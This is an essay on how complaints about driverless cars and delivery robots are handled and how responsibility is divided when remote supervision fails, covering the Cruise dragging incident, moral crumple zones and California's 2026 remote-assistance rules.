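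Jen Weaver, a member of Austin's Downtown Commission, said that companies serious about building relationships with the public would want to handle this communication themselves, and that she was sad to see it passed to the city (KVUE). She has a point about the cost to the city, but the city needs its own record for cases where a company's account is wrong or incomplete.

### Should the company, a regulator or an outsider decide?

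The operator can decide fastest because it has the recordings, knows how the machine works, and can pay a claim or change the software without asking anyone. If a robot regularly stops outside someone's front door, a quick change to the map is probably better than a formal investigation. But when the operator and the complainant disagree, the operator is judging its own conduct with evidence the complainant can't see.

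A public agency can demand that evidence. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of complaints, claims and citations about school buses, how the company first learned of each incident, and video from the cars and of any remote assistance. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow a fairer comparison than the raw totals. If Waymo failed to answer properly, it faced a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

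That is far more power than Gordon-Washington had. But companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. NHTSA also investigates defects across a fleet, so it won't decide what a company owes one injured person. More than a year after it began looking into how Waymo's vehicles behave around school buses, it was still asking whether the correction had worked. NHTSA told the Inquirer that a slow robot travelling mostly on sidewalks isn't a motor vehicle under its law, so complaints about one have to go to state or local officials.

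An independent investigator such as the NTSB has no permit to defend or product to sell. The NTSB made both Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation, so it can draw on what each knows. It can publish findings about its own side's mistakes as readily as anyone else's, but it can only recommend changes, not order them. Koopman expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months. No such body could investigate every minor collision with a pedestrian in that depth.

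| Who decides | Access to the machine's records | What it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Full | Pay, apologise, change the machine | Judges itself |
| Public agency | Can demand them, if the law covers the machine | Fine or restrict the operator, depending on its powers | Slow, and rarely settles individual claims |
| Independent investigator | Depends on its legal powers and on cooperation | Publish findings and recommend changes | Takes few cases |

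The European Union has created something between these for social media disputes. Under its Digital Services Act, a user whose post a platform has removed can take the dispute to a certified body independent of the platform. The user pays little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to accept the decision.

The share of disputed decisions that such a body reverses is useful to know, but it is not the platform's overall error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users dispute 100 of the removals and the body reverses 60. The reversal rate is 60 percent, but the body has found mistakes in only 0.6 percent of all removals. The real error rate could be higher, because many people don't appeal, but it is unlikely to be near 60 percent, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case.

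Robot disputes would be harder for a body like this to judge. It can read a deleted post in a minute, but for a collision it may need video from several cameras, the robot's planned path and a medical record. It could still handle ordinary cases if operators had to supply the recordings, because an outsider can usually tell from a video whether a robot was blocking a ramp, without knowing much about its software.

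### What a fair procedure needs

Besides a phone number, every machine should display its own name or number, readable from a safe distance. The person who takes the call should give the complainant a reference number and pass the case to the right public office, if there is one. Gordon-Washington shouldn't have needed to know that robots operating for Uber and Uber cars come under different authorities.

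The operator should save the recordings as soon as a complaint arrives, before anyone decides whether it has merit. If the operator then loses them, whoever decides the case should accept the complainant's account on the points the recordings would have settled, unless other evidence contradicts it. Otherwise, a company could benefit from losing a recording. This rule would be unfair if the complaint came months after the incident and the operator had already deleted the recordings on its normal schedule, so people also need to know how long they have to complain.

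Both sides should be able to see and respond to the relevant evidence. If the robot's video shows other people's faces, the operator can blur them. If the company says that showing its software's decisions would reveal a trade secret, an outside reviewer can examine those decisions in private. Someone other than the employee who was supervising the machine should judge the case, and a complainant who disagrees with the result should be able to appeal outside the company.

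The reply should explain what happened, what the company has decided and what it will change. If the company promises to change the machine, it should also give a date and a way to check the change. In Austin, the bus cameras provided that check. For a sidewalk robot, the city could count complaints at the same place before and after the change, or ask the operator for a month of stopping times at the ramp. A fall in complaints alone is weak evidence, since people may have given up complaining.

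### What it would cost

The basic procedure is probably affordable for a company with a large fleet. As an invented example, suppose an operator gets 2,000 complaints a year and spends 15 minutes recording each one and saving the video. That takes 500 hours. If a tenth of the complaints need a three-hour review, the reviews take another 600 hours. The total, 1,100 hours, is less than one full-time job. Sending 40 disputed cases to an outside body at $500 each would add $20,000. If the company gave every complaint a three-hour review instead, it would need 6,500 hours, or about four full-time workers, and people with serious injuries might wait behind complaints about flashing lights.

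It therefore makes sense to handle minor cases quickly and reserve full review for injuries, repeated problems and incidents that could have been much worse. A scratch from a 150-pound robot belongs in that last group. Companies would have to train staff to consider what could have happened as well as what did, because the next person in the robot's path might be a toddler or someone who can't step out of the way.

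Handling complaints has drawbacks beyond the staff hours it takes. Saved video can expose bystanders who had nothing to do with the incident. Easy compensation may attract false claims, although the robot's own cameras should make many of them easy to disprove. Companies will also reasonably worry that a frank explanation could help someone sue them. But they have chosen to send their machines among people who never signed up for the service, and it would be unfair to leave those people with the burden of finding out what happened.

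## Who is responsible when supervision fails?

An investigation can establish what a machine did without settling who should answer for it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean that someone caused the harm, which would have been less serious or would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. It can mean that other people think they acted wrongly and blame them for it. It can also mean that they are liable, with a legal duty to pay for the harm or accept a penalty, or that they are accountable, with a duty to explain what happened to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

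Whoever causes a failure may not be the one who deserves blame or has to pay for it. A remote agent who misreads a blurred picture may cause a crash without deserving blame, if any careful person would have misread it too. The agent's employer may still have to pay. A company can also be liable without explaining much. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt but never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

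Accountability also depends on who demands it. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, list courts, professional bodies, elected politicians, independent auditors and the public, each with different ways of applying pressure. They argue that meaningful control requires both a person in charge of the machine and a way for investigators to trace a decision back to someone who knew about the responsibility and accepted it. A remote agent can hardly have accepted responsibility for safety if the company says it isn't part of the job.

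### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people blame the nearest human, who had only limited control over what the system did. Elish compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person can end up protecting the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The automated system received the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room did not display it directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they misjudged the level. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but objects to an explanation that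 leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The rules for testing a machine can shift blame in the same way. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the software has still met the standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Remote assistance could produce the same result. A car that requests guidance from a remote operator and follows it may have worked as designed, even if the guidance was wrong.

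The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a faulty radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that the public heard of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had traced the cause. She expects crumple zones mostly in the days after a well-publicised accident, before the cause is known.

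### Uber's test driver and the Austin agent

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over if necessary. Video from inside the car showed the driver glancing down until just before the impact, and news coverage soon focused on her. The local police chief said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months after the crash, a preliminary federal report described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which might have stopped the car in time.

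This is a hard case for Elish's idea because the driver was far from powerless. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear instruction to watch the road. The NTSB's final report in 2019 found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

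So she deserved some of the blame, and Elish's definition, which requires limited control, fits her only partly. But the consequences were still lopsided, because Uber designed a job that people are known to do badly and only she was convicted of a crime.

The remote agent in the Austin school bus case had much less control than Uber's driver. The agent had no brake, watched the scene from Michigan and answered a question that the software had chosen. One trade publication blamed human error in its headline, as newspapers did after Three Mile Island. But the NTSB has not named the agent, and regulators have put their questions to Waymo, so the agent has not become a crumple zone, at least in public.

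We don't know what happened inside the company. Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate after a mistake, which protects the public if the agent was careless. But if the picture was misleading, the next agent would probably make the same mistake.

Members of the public can absorb blame too. Elish notes that other drivers often rear-ended Google's early self-driving cars and were officially at fault, although Google's cars may have been driving in ways that people didn't expect. Chaney's collision with a delivery robot may be a similar case. In Serve's account, he was the one who moved, even though its robot had just put itself in his path.

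### What is the person there to do?

Laws and company policies often call for a "human in the loop" without specifying the person's purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that person can have. The examples in the table apply these roles to supervision teams.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch the system's mistakes | Rejects a false face match |
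| Resilience | Keep things safe when the system fails | Orders a stranded car to stop |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explains why a refund was refused |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Listens to a wrongly stopped shopper |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Signs a crash report |
| Stand-in | Show that a human took part | Approves every alert without looking |
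| Friction | Slow a decision down | Makes a second check before anyone acts |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | Stays on after automation takes over the task |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Guides a blind rider to the car |

Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be useless at another. An agent who can calm a frightened passenger, for example, may not be good at reading traffic signals. The worst arrangement is to make someone accountable without giving them the power to correct anything, because they can only take the blame.

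Crootof and colleagues also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The pair can also have the weaknesses of both. For example, the machine may fail to detect a problem after the person has stopped paying attention because the machine is usually right.

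In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people are generally bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes, so a rule requiring human oversight gives false reassurance. The rule lets an agency adopt a faulty system and then avoid accountability for the harm, because a human was supposed to be checking.

Green's argument concerns government decisions, and human checks can help elsewhere. The supermarket staff who checked facial recognition alerts in New Zealand probably spared many shoppers an accusation. But Green is right that someone has to test whether human checks work. An operator that cites its remote staff as a safeguard should be able to say how often they are wrong, and the robotaxi companies have not published that.

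### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that to oversee a machine effectively, a person must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, have enough self-control to act deliberately, and intend to do the job properly. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the situation.

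Suppose a remote agent has to tell a driverless car whether a traffic light is green. The agent has some power, because a "yes" can send the car into the junction. But if the only choices are "yes" and "no", an agent who can't see the light properly has no good option. A button for "I can't tell, stay where you are" would give the agent the power to avoid a mistake.

The agent also needs a clear, recent picture and to know what the car will do with the answer. A "yes" might make the car set off immediately, or it might be one of several pieces of evidence the car uses. Agents have less self-control when they are exhausted or working against a timer. Their intentions are usually good, but a company can distort them by rewarding fast answers more than correct ones.

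*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects these conditions to how companies design jobs. It argues that stimulating work and some autonomy help people stay attentive, and that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Agents who answer isolated questions from one car after another get little stimulation or autonomy.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes between people who only monitor a system, people who give a single answer at the end of the process, and people who work with the system throughout. A single answer is the easiest to trace because the log shows one question, one reply and one name, but this can make the person who answered look more responsible than they were. The software determined what to ask, when to ask and which pictures to send, and any of those choices could have caused the mistake. The paper warns that such failures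 are often outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making scapegoats of the people involved.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public readily blames the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

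In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked participants how much responsibility belonged to the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid. This finding is close to what Elish would predict.

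Overseers may see their own responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. Unlike the other two experiments, which measured how outsiders judged someone else, this one measured how people felt about their own part. Together, the three experiments suggest that a supervisor with no real choice could feel little responsibility and still get most of the blame.

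None of these experiments included a remote agent. People may blame a worker in a distant office less than a driver they can picture at the wheel. But they may blame the worker more if the company announces that its software worked and the worker gave the wrong answer.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled. Less than two seconds after she separated from the other car, the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over. After less than a tenth of a second, the car moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, until it detected that one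 wheel was turning differently from the others.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to pull over, but a map error kept the software from recognising this.

The car alerted its remote staff but, as Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, began to pull over without waiting for a reply. According to Cruise's interview notes, one remote worker could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. If the notes are right, these workers had some of the knowledge but none of the power that Sterz and colleagues describe, because they knew that something was badly wrong but had no chance to stop it.

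The notes are the best available evidence of what the remote staff saw, but they are weak. Cruise did not interview the workers until more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to examine its dealings with regulators, learned of these two workers only after mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

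### Who knew, and when

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, shows how news of the dragging moved through the company.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The Cruise car hits the woman and drags her |
| Later that evening | A contractor at the scene photographs a trail of blood |
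| 2:14 a.m. | The full video is ready, but nobody gets a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts in a chat with 77 colleagues that the car moved after the impact |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and leave their press statement unchanged |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs federal regulators at NHTSA without mentioning it |
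| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a written crash report that omits the dragging |

The news moved up the company slowly at first, but it reached senior leaders before any of that day's meetings with officials. Nobody then took charge of passing it on. Quinn Emanuel wrote that there was "no captain of the ship". Leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident. Their press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

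For the meetings with officials, Cruise planned to play the video and wait for questions. Preparation notes for the NHTSA meeting describe the dragging as the "Biggest issue candidly". But the video kept freezing on an engineer's home internet connection, and NHTSA's staff did not see all of it. One of them asked whether remote staff could detect that a pedestrian was trapped. The engineer said yes, and nobody from Cruise added that the car had dragged the woman.

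City police, fire and transport officials saw the video properly that day and discussed the dragging with Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which said it learned about the car's second movement from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The written reports omitted the dragging for a different reason. NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form, but Cruise had given the main responsibility for these reports to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. His superiors reviewed the first report and didn't add it. No one reviewed the ten-day update he filed, which also left it out. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November.

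Quinn Emanuel held senior lawyers, government affairs staff and the company's leaders responsible, rather than the paralegal and the engineer with the bad connection, who would have been easy to blame. Much of the senior leadership left in December.

### Was it deliberate?

Quinn Emanuel said the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

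Cruise sent NHTSA the full video an hour before the incomplete report, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from that agency. But the law firm worked for Cruise and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that GM was also a client, and that the law firm's report leaves out GM's internal discussions. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so Cruise's admission doesn't prove what each employee intended, but it is still stronger evidence than a favourable finding that Cruise paid for.

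Several authorities penalized Cruise. NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting. The agreement in the criminal case added a $500,000 fine and allowed for prosecution if Cruise broke its terms within three years. Cruise offered to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission for $75,000, and the commission asked it to justify that figure. The commission eventually fined Cruise the maximum, $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise took to give a full account, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*.

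These penalties come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The California State Assembly notes that the company never regained permission to operate in the state without a human driver, and that GM later stopped funding it.

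SFist also reports that the commission declined the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise commissioned. That report is therefore the most detailed public account of who knew what.

### Does "assistance" let companies avoid responsibility?

In the Cruise case, the remote staff had no chance to influence the car. Koopman is more worried about cases in which remote staff do influence the car. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider, who had a green light, fell and slid, but no injuries were reported.

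The industry still describes these remote workers as advisers with no responsibility for safety, which Koopman calls a way to dodge accountability. By that description, the worker isn't responsible because the computer was driving, but a computer can't pay damages or feel remorse. Koopman also expects competition to push companies towards the cheapest remote staff that regulators allow. He says nobody would be responsible if, for example, an untrained, sleepy teenager in another country told a robotaxi in Oklahoma to go and it killed a pedestrian.

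A victim's family could still sue the company, but the case might be hard to win. Yoshida's *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* reports Koopman's explanation that if the worker officially has no safety role, the family may be unable to base its claim on the worker's carelessness. It would then have to show that the product was defective, which is harder and more expensive.

The companies reply that the automated system always drives, even when a human agent advises it. This position has one clear advantage for frontline staff, because a company that says its software makes every driving decision will find it awkward to blame an agent for one.

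Koopman's preferred rule is close to the companies' position. He would treat the computer as the driver and hold its manufacturer accountable for negligent driving, even when the computer was following bad advice. They disagree about what follows from saying that the system drives. An injured person has someone to hold responsible if the company accepts the system's mistakes as its own, including those that started with its staff, but gains nothing if the company says this only to clear its staff of blame.

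The companies' position also weakens the case for inspecting the remote work. If agents have no part in safety, regulators have little reason to examine their training, hours or error rates. Yet Yoshida notes that companies praise their agents' qualifications and close monitoring when asked about them. Qualifications and monitoring would matter much less if an agent's wrong answer could never hurt anyone.

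### Who should answer?

Reformers have suggested several ways to close these gaps. The table shows what each might have changed at Cruise and what it would do after an agent gives a car a wrong answer.

| Proposal | At Cruise | After an agent's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator answers for everything | The woman would not have to prove which part of the system failed | The company pays, whoever made the mistake |
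| Named safety officer | Someone senior would have to approve the crash report | Someone senior has to defend the training and the way the software asks questions |
| Shared logs | Regulators could have seen the second movement without relying on a video call | Investigators see the question, the picture and the reply |
| Protection for frontline staff | Remote workers might have spoken sooner and more freely | The agent can admit the mistake without expecting to lose the job |

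Holding the operator responsible for everything is simplest for an injured person. The operator chose the software, the staffing and the streets, so it is also best placed to prevent the next accident. But a company can pay without explaining what went wrong, especially if it settles privately, and it might treat payments as a running cost if they cost less than hiring more agents. The operator's responsibility would also need limits, because the hit-and-run driver in San Francisco bore a large share of the responsibility too.

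Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every crash report, together with a lawyer who knows the regulations. This would probably have helped at Cruise, where many people knew about the dragging but none of them had the job of making sure the report mentioned it. The officer also needs the authority to delay a launch or take cars off the road, or they will take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent.

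Koopman wants states to require logs that identify the person involved in each remote interaction. If the logs recorded only that agent's name and answer, it would be easy to blame the agent and miss the designers' part in the failure. The logs should also keep the picture the agent saw, the time allowed, the software's own estimate and the reason for the request. Investigators could then check whether most other trained agents would make the same mistake given the same picture, in which case retraining one person would achieve little.

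Logs can't record everything people noticed, so frontline staff need to feel safe talking. At Cruise, the law firm Quinn Emanuel could not interview four contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused after losing their jobs. A company should take statements within a day or so of a serious incident and promise not to punish honest mistakes or reports that embarrass managers.

That promise shouldn't cover recklessness. A safety driver who looks at a phone instead of the road should still face consequences, but her employer should have to explain how it supervised her.

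## What does the law require of supervision teams and their employers?

On 28 April 2026 California adopted its first rules for the people who advise driverless cars from a distance. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV calls its new autonomous vehicle regulations the most comprehensive in the country. Many of them carry out AB 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about robotaxis.

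The rules apply to cars and trucks on public roads. They don't protect a wheelchair user who meets a delivery robot on a ramp, and any right to speak to a person instead of a chatbot comes from consumer law.

### Advising or driving

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* follows the engineering standard J3016 in distinguishing remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who advise the car. Assistants may also tell the car to fall back to a safe stop or give it a new goal. The department's draft had departed from the standard. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the wording after the industry objected.

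The boundary between remote driver and assistant is still unclear, because the same rules count recognising and classifying objects as part of driving. An agent who tells a car whether a school bus has its signals on is doing that in real time, so on a strict reading the agent is a remote driver. It is more natural to see the agent as an assistant who gives the car information, but Koopman's argument that identifying an object is part of driving has some support in the legal text. The classification matters because the two jobs have very different entry requirements.

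| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years | Valid now |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No rule |
| Training | Certified for each task | Certified for each type of request |
| Employer's plan to reduce fatigue | Required | Not required |
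| Limit on working hours | Only for heavy trucks | None |

These requirements also apply to commercial services, under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

The department has told the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence meets the requirement, so Waymo can keep using its agents in the Philippines. Motional's few agents who have no licence because of a disability could not advise cars in California. The rules list training in the driving software, the tools and when to escalate a case, but not in California's traffic laws, which the test for a foreign licence doesn't cover either. Companies must also check that a person is ready for each type of request.

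The rules don't set a minimum number of agents. A company has to describe how it decides how many it needs, and its application for a driverless permit must include the average and maximum latency of its connections. Waymo gave Senator Markey only medians, so the regulator should now learn more than he did. The public may not learn more, because companies can redact confidential business information in the copy that others can request. Companies also don't have to include in their monthly reports how often cars request help, the figure Markey most wanted.

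### Thirty seconds to answer

Since 1 July 2026, companies that run driverless cars in California have had to staff an emergency phone line whenever a car is on a public road, and answer calls within 30 seconds. An official standing beside a car must be able to reach someone just as fast through a two-way voice link. The California DMV applies the same limits to commercial robotaxis and test cars.

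The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a receptionist who only takes messages does not qualify. Someone on the team must also be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Remote assistants must be able to hold a car where it has stopped, and during a traffic stop they may not let it move unless an officer tells them to.

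AB 1777 called for the phone line more than a year before the San Francisco blackout, during which a dispatcher waited 53 minutes on hold. The 30-second limit prohibits a wait like that, but it covers only the time taken to answer. A company could answer in ten seconds, agree that its car is blocking a fire engine, and take half an hour to move it without breaking the limit. The rule was three days old when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck after San Francisco's fireworks. Some had flat batteries, so a quick answer would not have been enough to get them moving.

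It is also hard to tell whether companies meet the limit. They certify to the department that they do, but they don't have to include how long callers waited in their monthly reports on stuck cars. City dispatchers could check by timing their own calls. A drill with 30 calls in an hour would be a better test than one call on a quiet morning, since phone lines can fail when many people call at once.

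The limit protects "emergency response officials", such as dispatchers, police officers and firefighters. It does not cover bystanders, who may still have to call 911 and wait for an official to contact the company.

An officer may also need to know what a car is about to do before anyone answers. An earlier draft of the rules required an indicator, visible from outside the car, that showed first responders when the car would remain stopped. The final rules require only a light inside the cabin that shows whether the automated system is on. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that the department had accepted industry arguments and made emergency scenes more dangerous. Waymo's later recall over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals supports this objection. An outside light could have warned officers that the car was about to move, though it would not have corrected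 the software's mistake.

### Two minutes to send an order

Emergency officials can now send companies an "emergency geofencing message" telling them to keep their cars out of an area. A street address is enough to identify the area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it for as long as the official specifies.

The company must issue its order within two minutes, but the rules set no deadline for the last car to leave, so the street may not be clear by then. The California DMV warns that a company whose cars stay in or enter the area can face permit restrictions. However, a car that has stopped because it can't find a way forward won't be able to obey the order.

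The power suits a fire or a shooting on one block. It would have been much less useful in the blackout that covered a third of San Francisco, where vehicles leaving the area would have had to cross more of the dark signals that were already causing requests for help. Officials must also prepare before an emergency. Once an agency gives notice that it wants to send these messages, a company has 30 business days to supply what the agency needs.

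### Which stuck cars count

Since late August 2026, companies have had to file monthly reports on vehicle immobilisations. For each one, they must give the place, the time, how many minutes the car was stopped and who moved it. They must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres. Before that, the department knew of such stops only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

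An immobilisation is narrowly defined as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car, or a person at the scene or a remote driver has to drive it. During the blackout, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, but people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. On a strict reading, a company would report the retrievals but not the cars that blocked a lane for ten minutes until a remote assistant answered. The reporting form has an option for a car that moved on a remote assistant's command, so the department may want those cases too. The department should say so, because long waits for an answer would show whether a company has enough staff.

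California also stopped collecting disengagement reports, which recorded every time a test car's automated mode switched off. The department decided that these were of little use for assessing safety, since drivers often took over as a precaution. Companies now report only the cases in which a test driver took over because a system had failed. The change is sensible for judging the software, but researchers such as Goodall used the old figures to estimate how many remote workers a fleet would need. The new reports are poorly suited to that because a car can need help without anything having failed.

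### A ticket without a fine

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, there is no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees this happen has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the company instead. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes what happens after the officer issues the notice.

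An officer who has pulled the car over can tell the remote worker that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to an employee at the scene. The company must send it to the department within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer thought the driving put someone at risk, they can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. A company that sends a notice late can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

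The department can then ask for video and sensor data. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told the Miami Herald that the department reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must correct.

After a traffic stop, the department depends on the company to report itself. The State Assembly's paper points out that police don't have to send the department a copy of the notice, but this is true only of traffic stops. If an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, the rules require the officer to send copies to both the company and the department within 72 hours. Requiring a copy after traffic stops too would close the gap at almost no cost.

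The department also starts the 72-hour deadline when the company receives the notice. AB 1777 started it when the officer issued the notice, but let the department choose a different limit. A notice left in an empty car could sit there for hours before anyone finds it. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo car drove around San Francisco in November with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield. If a remote worker has spoken to the officer, the company already knows about the notice, so the 72 hours should start with that conversation.

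A notice carries no fine or other set penalty. Under the section of AB 1777 printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened. A human driver who runs a red light would be fined and could eventually lose their licence.

Fines might not achieve much, however, because a company can absorb thousands of small ones as a cost of doing business. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* reports that Waymo's cars got 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July. The fines since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million, or a little under $120 each. Waymo's service grew quickly over the same period, so the totals don't show whether each car was parking worse.

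A requirement to fix the software is more useful than a $120 fine, if the department imposes that requirement. Companies and the public currently can't predict what the department would do after ten notices for the same mistake. The department could set a threshold, such as three notices for the same violation in a month, at which a company must explain what caused the violations and prove that it has fixed the cause.

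There doesn't seem to be a public count of the notices officers have issued. Comparing companies would also require the number of miles each had driven, and police in one city may write notices more readily than police in another.

### The freeway restriction

Under California's old rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars began blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the department was reluctant to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The 2026 rules let the department limit how many cars a company operates and where, when and in what weather they drive, or require a person on board. The department imposed such a limit on Waymo in November 2026.

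On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the company then faced restrictions and had to make corrections. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, three cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On 10 November, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

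The next day, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. The restriction covers both testing and paid trips. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

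An imminent hazard exists if a severe injury is substantially likely unless the department acts before finishing its investigation. Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but the test concerns future harm. Three cars driving into a work zone could meet it without touching anyone, especially after a recall that was supposed to stop them from doing so.

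Waymo also paused freeway trips in other states, which California had no power to order. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The recall over closed freeway lanes, which Rivers describes, followed later in November.

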